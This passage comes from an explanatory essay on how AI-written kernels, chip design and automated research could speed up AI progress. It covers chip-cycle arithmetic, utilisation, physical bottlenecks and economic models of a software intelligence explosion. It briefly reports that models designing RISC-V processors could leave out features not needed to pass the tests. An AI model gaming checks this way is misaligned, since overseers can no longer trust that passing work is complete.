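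The two sides tested different things. Google can't publish its TPU layouts, so outsiders can't check its comparison of AlphaChip with its engineers. The San Diego results don't cover AlphaChip as Google uses it. AlphaChip's use in real TPUs shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but they could still be worse than a commercial tool's. The dispute also concerns only one step of the layout, so even a clear win for Google would shorten the whole cycle only slightly.

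Verification is probably more important, because a missed fault can require another round of fabrication. When a model rewrites an existing circuit, tools can often prove that the new version behaves identically to the old one. OpenAI's models checked their rewrites this way, using tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software. Jalapeño as a whole still had to pass the industry's standard checks before tape-out, and Ho says there is "no real alternative today" to those checks.

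A new circuit has no earlier version to compare it with. OpenAI asked five models to design two small RISC-V processors from written requirements and make them as fast as possible. All five scored higher than when they improved the existing processors. But OpenAI checked the designs only by simulation and let them grow to 16 times the original area. The models could also leave out features they did not need to pass the tests. As with CCC, what the models build depends on what the checks cover, and a mistake in a chip is much more expensive to fix than one in software.

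### Factories, memory and power

An advanced chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, many of which take a fixed time for physical or chemical reasons. AI can help a factory waste fewer chips or schedule its machines better, but it can't make a layer form in a tenth of the time. The chip must then be packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity. New factories for chips, packages or memory take years to build.

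Power is often the tightest limit. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI's data centres are limited more by power than by money or floor space. Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building it and buying the chips, so some operators install gas turbines on site.

The scarcest of these supplies determines how many chips a company can use:

chips in use = min(chips made, memory for chips, packaging for chips, power for chips)

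Suppose a company can get 1.2 million chips, memory for 1 million, packaging for 1.1 million and power for 800,000. If AI makes the circuits smaller, so that each silicon wafer yields 10% more chips, the company still can't run more than 800,000. If AI instead cuts the power each chip needs by 20%, the company can run 1 million, which is as many as it has memory for. Better kernels let each chip do more with the same power, though they don't add chips. So AI can partly make up for a physical shortage if it helps the company use the scarce resource more efficiently.

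### One generation with the software stages cut by 90%

Now suppose AI cuts every software stage in the first table by 90% and leaves the rest unchanged, including the first tests, which are partly physical:

| Stage | Months before | Months after |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture to tape-out | 28 | 2.8 |
| First chips | 6 | 6 |
| First tests | 3 | 3 |
| Corrected version | 6 | 6 |
| Production and installation | 9 | 9 |
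| Kernels | 18 | 1.8 |
| Total | 70 | 28.6 |

The whole process becomes about 2.4 times as fast. Even if the software took no time, 24 months would remain. The largest further saving would come from getting the chip right the first time. If better verification software removed the need to manufacture a corrected version, the total would fall to 22.6 months.

New chips would not necessarily come out 2.4 times as often, because companies work on several generations at once. OpenAI's second chip is already close to tape-out, and its third is in development. Ho doubts that the company will do one fast project straight after another, because the underlying technology has to improve first. He doesn't want to replace a fleet of chips for a gain of 2%.

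The shorter cycle would mainly make each chip more up to date. In the slow version, engineers settle the architecture about four years before the chip is in wide use, and by then AI models may work quite differently. The fast version would cut that gap to about two years.

Having good kernels sooner would also let companies get more work out of each chip. If a chip stays in use for five years and runs at 80% of its eventual speed for the first 18 months, it does the work of 56.4 months at full speed. If good kernels bring it to full speed after 1.8 months instead, it does the work of 59.6 months, about 6% more.

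## How much AI progress would speed up

Good kernels that arrive sooner let a chip do about 6% more work over its life. To see what that means for AI progress, it helps to compare it with the growth of effective compute, which has three factors:

effective compute = hardware × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

Hardware means the peak arithmetic that a company's chips can perform in a given time. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little arithmetic it takes to get a given result. For example, it doubles if a new training method needs half as much arithmetic to produce an equally good model. A company with twice as many chips as last year, 1.25 times the utilisation and three times the algorithmic efficiency has 7.5 times the effective compute.

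Low-level work can raise any of the three:

| Work | Factor it raises | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels or compilers for the same calculation | Utilisation | Google's tile-size rule for Gemini |
| Kernels that do less arithmetic | Algorithmic efficiency | Muon with four large multiplications instead of ten |
| Fast kernels for a new model design | Algorithmic efficiency, if the design is better | A new kind of attention |
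| Ports to other makers' chips | Hardware, because the company can use more chips | Claude on AMD's MI355X |
| Smaller or faster circuits | Hardware | Jalapeño's matrix unit |

### What higher utilisation is worth

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so the gain from raising it has a ceiling. Suppose a training run uses 40% of its chips' peak speed and AI-written kernels raise that to 80%. Effective compute doubles, but this can happen only once. According to figures in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the computing power that goes into training has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. At 5 times a year, it doubles in

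12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 5.2 months

so the better kernels are worth about five months of ordinary hardware growth. Algorithmic efficiency is growing too. Estimates run from about 1.5 to 10 times a year. At 3 times a year, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use in their own calculation, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Measured against that, the doubling is worth only three months:

| Utilisation rises from 40% to | Gain | Months of hardware growth (5 times a year) | Months of total growth (15 times a year) |
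|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 times | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 71%, as in FlashAttention-4 on a B200 | 1.78 times | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2 times | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 2.5 times | 6.8 | 4.1 |

The starting point of 40% is realistic. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on H100s in 2024. Leading companies rarely publish this number for newer models. If a run like Meta's reached 71% throughout, the gain would equal about four to five months of hardware growth. This estimate is optimistic because 71% is the best result for one kernel, and a large run also spends time moving data between chips. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training time equals about two days of hardware growth.

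These gains would matter more if hardware grew more slowly. If a power shortage limited training compute to doubling each year, doubling utilisation would be equivalent to a full year of that growth.

### Why serving may have more room than training

When a model writes answers, memory usually limits its speed. With 64 users at once, the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the earlier example allows only 62 operations per byte, while a Rubin GPU needs about 208 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even a perfect kernel would reach only 30% utilisation. To go faster than that kernel, engineers have to reduce how many bytes the chip reads for each token. They can process more users together, or store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory traffic for weights by three quarters but may make the answers worse.

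Serving software also has to work for many combinations of model, chip and load, and the first version is often very slow. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro became 110 times as fast on AMD's MI355X within 26 days. A large training run, by contrast, is a single expensive job, so engineers have good reason to tune it before it starts.

Faster serving also increasingly speeds up research, because AI agents now do part of the research and run on the same kind of serving software. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If serving became twice as fast, OpenAI could run twice as many of these agents on the same chips. Faster serving also speeds up reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many answers before the training program can score them.

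### A head start or a faster pace

Three hypothetical companies each grow their effective compute 15-fold a year. In January, one doubles its utilisation by writing better kernels. From then on it has twice the effective compute of the company that changes nothing, which is a constant three-month lead. The third starts improving its algorithms 4-fold a year instead of 3-fold, so its effective compute grows 20-fold a year. It has 1.33 times as much as the unchanged company after one year and 2.37 times as much after three, by which time it has passed the company with better kernels.

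Faster kernels could contribute to a lasting rise of this kind in several ways, most directly by letting researchers run more experiments on each chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program suggests that small experiments could be sped up by far more than 40% to 80%. But large experiments probably use most of the compute, and engineers are more likely to have tuned those already.

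Researchers could also test new model designs more fairly. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks lost out this way for decades, until GPUs made them fast enough. If agents can write a decent kernel for any new design in a day, fewer designs will lose because they lack one. Nobody knows how many good designs failed for this reason, so the gain could be negligible or larger than all the other gains. Good kernels would also solve only part of the problem, because a design that keeps reading from scattered places in memory will stay slow on a chip built for large matrix multiplications.

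Using new chips sooner mostly gives a head start in each generation. It would permanently raise the pace only if better chips also came out more often. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of feedback, through software, chip technology and chip production. The last two have to wait for factories, so most of the debate about sudden acceleration concerns software alone.

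Better AI can write better kernels, which help to train better AI. But this loop soon reaches a limit if it only raises utilisation. Cunningham and colleagues use kernels as their example of a "low ceiling". If kernels are at 50% of their maximum efficiency, all future work on them can at most double their speed. They expect such loops to cause a "growth spurt" that ends when AI has used up the easy improvements and the rest of the work limits how fast progress can go. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit for a program's running time.

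### When faster research leads to even faster research

Economists describe the whole software loop with a model that they first used for ordinary innovation. In the version that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses, software grows at the rate

growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of the technology (for simplicity, algorithmic efficiency), R is research effort, and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find, so each further percent of progress takes more effort than the last.

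With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down as A rises. Now suppose AI does all the research. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles as well. The growth rate then changes in proportion to A^(λ − β). Everything depends on the ratio

r = λ / β

which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, growth slows.

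Take λ = 1 and let the first doubling of efficiency take six months. With β = 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With β = 1.25, r is 0.8 and each takes 19% longer:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Third | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Fifth | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Tenth | 28.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
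| All ten together | 148 | 60 | 35 |

When r is 1.25, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 46 months, so it must stop being true before then. One reason is that each trip around the loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per trip falls rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential. An agent can improve a kernel in a day and put it to use almost immediately, but a better training method helps only after someone has trained a new model with it, which can take months. The tenth doubling in the right-hand column may already be too fast to leave time for training a new model.

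By the same equation, more experiments per chip don't permanently speed up progress on their own. Suppose faster code doubles the number of experiments, while people still do the research and their effort keeps growing as before. If people and experiments matter equally, research effort is multiplied by the square root of 2, a 41% increase. With λ = 1, progress is 41% faster at first, but researchers then reach the harder ideas sooner and the pace falls back. If r is 1, algorithmic efficiency ends up 41% higher than it would have been, which is just under four months of progress if efficiency triples every year. Progress speeds up permanently only if research effort keeps growing at a faster rate than before, for example because AI does a growing share of the work.

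### Is the return above one?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli has efficiency rising about 2.5 times a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4 times. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, this gives 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. He compares his result with earlier ones, including those of Davidson and Houlden at the research organisation Forethought and those of Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*:

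| Software | Best estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI at a fixed level of performance, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Nearly all the ranges include 1, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.5 to 7.5 a year. His preferred measure is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score on a science test. Other researchers inferred that fall from the prices of a few open models.

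Better serving kernels also lower those prices, so part of the past growth in efficiency may have come from rising utilisation, which can't continue forever. If so, the estimate of r is too high for predicting what happens once kernels are close to the roofline.

### Forethought's argument and the compute objection

Forethought's researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI improving AI software faster and faster without more hardware. They consider this plausible once AI can do all AI research, because the returns to software research seem high enough and software progress doesn't require building new factories. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten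 years of progress into that time.

The strongest objection is that AI research depends on experiments. A million AI researchers may have brilliant ideas, but they still have to test them on the same number of chips. They can run their experiments more efficiently up to a point, and after that, the harder ideas slow them down. Tom Davidson sets out the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) using a standard formula from economics:

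speed of progress = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and today's level of each is 1. The number ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If it is negative, progress has an upper limit however much labour there is. With K fixed at 1, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ):

| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
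| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | none |

Epoch AI used −0.4, based on a study of American factories. With that value, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Faster kernels act like extra chips, so if they made all experiments run twice as fast, every limit in the table would double, though again only once.

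Davidson has several replies:

- The studies behind these values of ρ typically observed twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital. Nobody has tested the formula for a thousandfold change.
- They measured the effect of more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.
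- Research needs experiments more than it needs chips, and better algorithms make each experiment cheaper. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. Algorithmic progress did not slow down as a result.
- AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to work without large experiments.

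He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so the limits would matter mainly in the later stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

The argument from the shrinking number of large experiments is the most persuasive, because it draws on what happened in AI itself. The survey is weaker evidence, since its eight respondents were guessing about a hypothetical company. Davidson also rejects most of the economists' values because they imply limits he finds too low, but those limits are what is in dispute.

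Small experiments may not be enough, because Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic progress and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. If AI then raised A to 1,000, capability would stay at 10,000 until the company had more chips. However, researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed number of chips, they would look for improvements that work at their current scale.

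### Measuring whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace people with computing power, they should have bought much more of it per employee. The size of that response is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). A value above 1 means people and computing power can replace each other well enough to avoid a hard limit.

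In the first model, σ is 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 10% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 26% more computing power per employee. A value this high would largely remove the objection that limited computing power would hold back AI progress.

Their second model counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Such experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than computing became cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if researchers can't do without such experiments. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. A software explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time,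 which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The two models lead to opposite conclusions from the same 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI's research compute was about nine times its training compute in 2024. A constant error wouldn't change the results, but the ratio may well have changed over ten years, and the second model is especially sensitive to such changes. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents did much of the work. For now, the data don't show whether a thousand extra AI researchers would be useful or would be held up by a shortage of GPUs.

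### How strong the feedback is in 2026

AI clearly does more of the research than it did a year ago. Anthropic has divided its work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and used its own models to rate how far each is automated. By this measure Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic doesn't publish the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them. The company also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and code review can become the new bottleneck.

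Self-reported productivity gains are closer to the model's input, but they vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues use the higher figure to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and multiply three numbers:

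(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. The last number is about 6.5, based on how the index rises with training compute. The condition therefore holds if one more index point raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has quadrupled since then, each point raised it by 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9%. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the 15% threshold.

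Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to people's work, while research effort includes experiments. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people became four times as productive and nothing else changed, research effort would rise by a factor of about 4^(1/3), or 1.6.

This allows a rough estimate of the acceleration so far. If no work were duplicated, 1.6 times the effort would at first raise algorithmic progress from 3-fold a year to 5.7-fold. If training compute still grew 5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 29-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Each doubling of effective compute would take about 19% less time, so overall AI progress would be about 24% faster. At that pace, five years of normal progress would take about four years, which is far from an explosion.

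Cunningham and colleagues also find that recent models have helped researchers more per point than early ones did, which the average doesn't show. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but, given this trend, seem to be getting stronger. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's nine authors call its numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

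Tadepalli's estimate, from late October 2026, is more favourable to an explosion. He sets two conditions for one. AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough, or the remaining human work will hold up progress. It also has to become more efficient quickly enough, or the company will have to spread the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. Each condition has its own return, and the lower of the two determines whether an explosion happens.

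AI seems to be taking over tasks fast enough. Tadepalli combines METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with data on how long such tasks take people. He estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needs a person. If people do half the research now, one doubling leaves them with 20% and the next with 8%. After he removes progress that came from more training compute, the return is 3.45, well above 1.

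The return for efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table above, which is barely enough. When Tadepalli draws all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the published estimates disagree. His model leaves out the compute for experiments, so it doesn't address the main objection to Forethought's argument.

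AI-written kernels affect the weaker condition directly, because faster kernels let a chip run more AI researchers. Doubling serving speed would equal about nine months of efficiency growth at the rate Tadepalli assumes, 2.5 times a year. But his condition requires efficiency to keep doubling, and kernels can provide only the first one or two doublings before they reach memory and arithmetic limits. The rest would have to come from better model designs and training methods, which are harder to test automatically than a kernel's speed.
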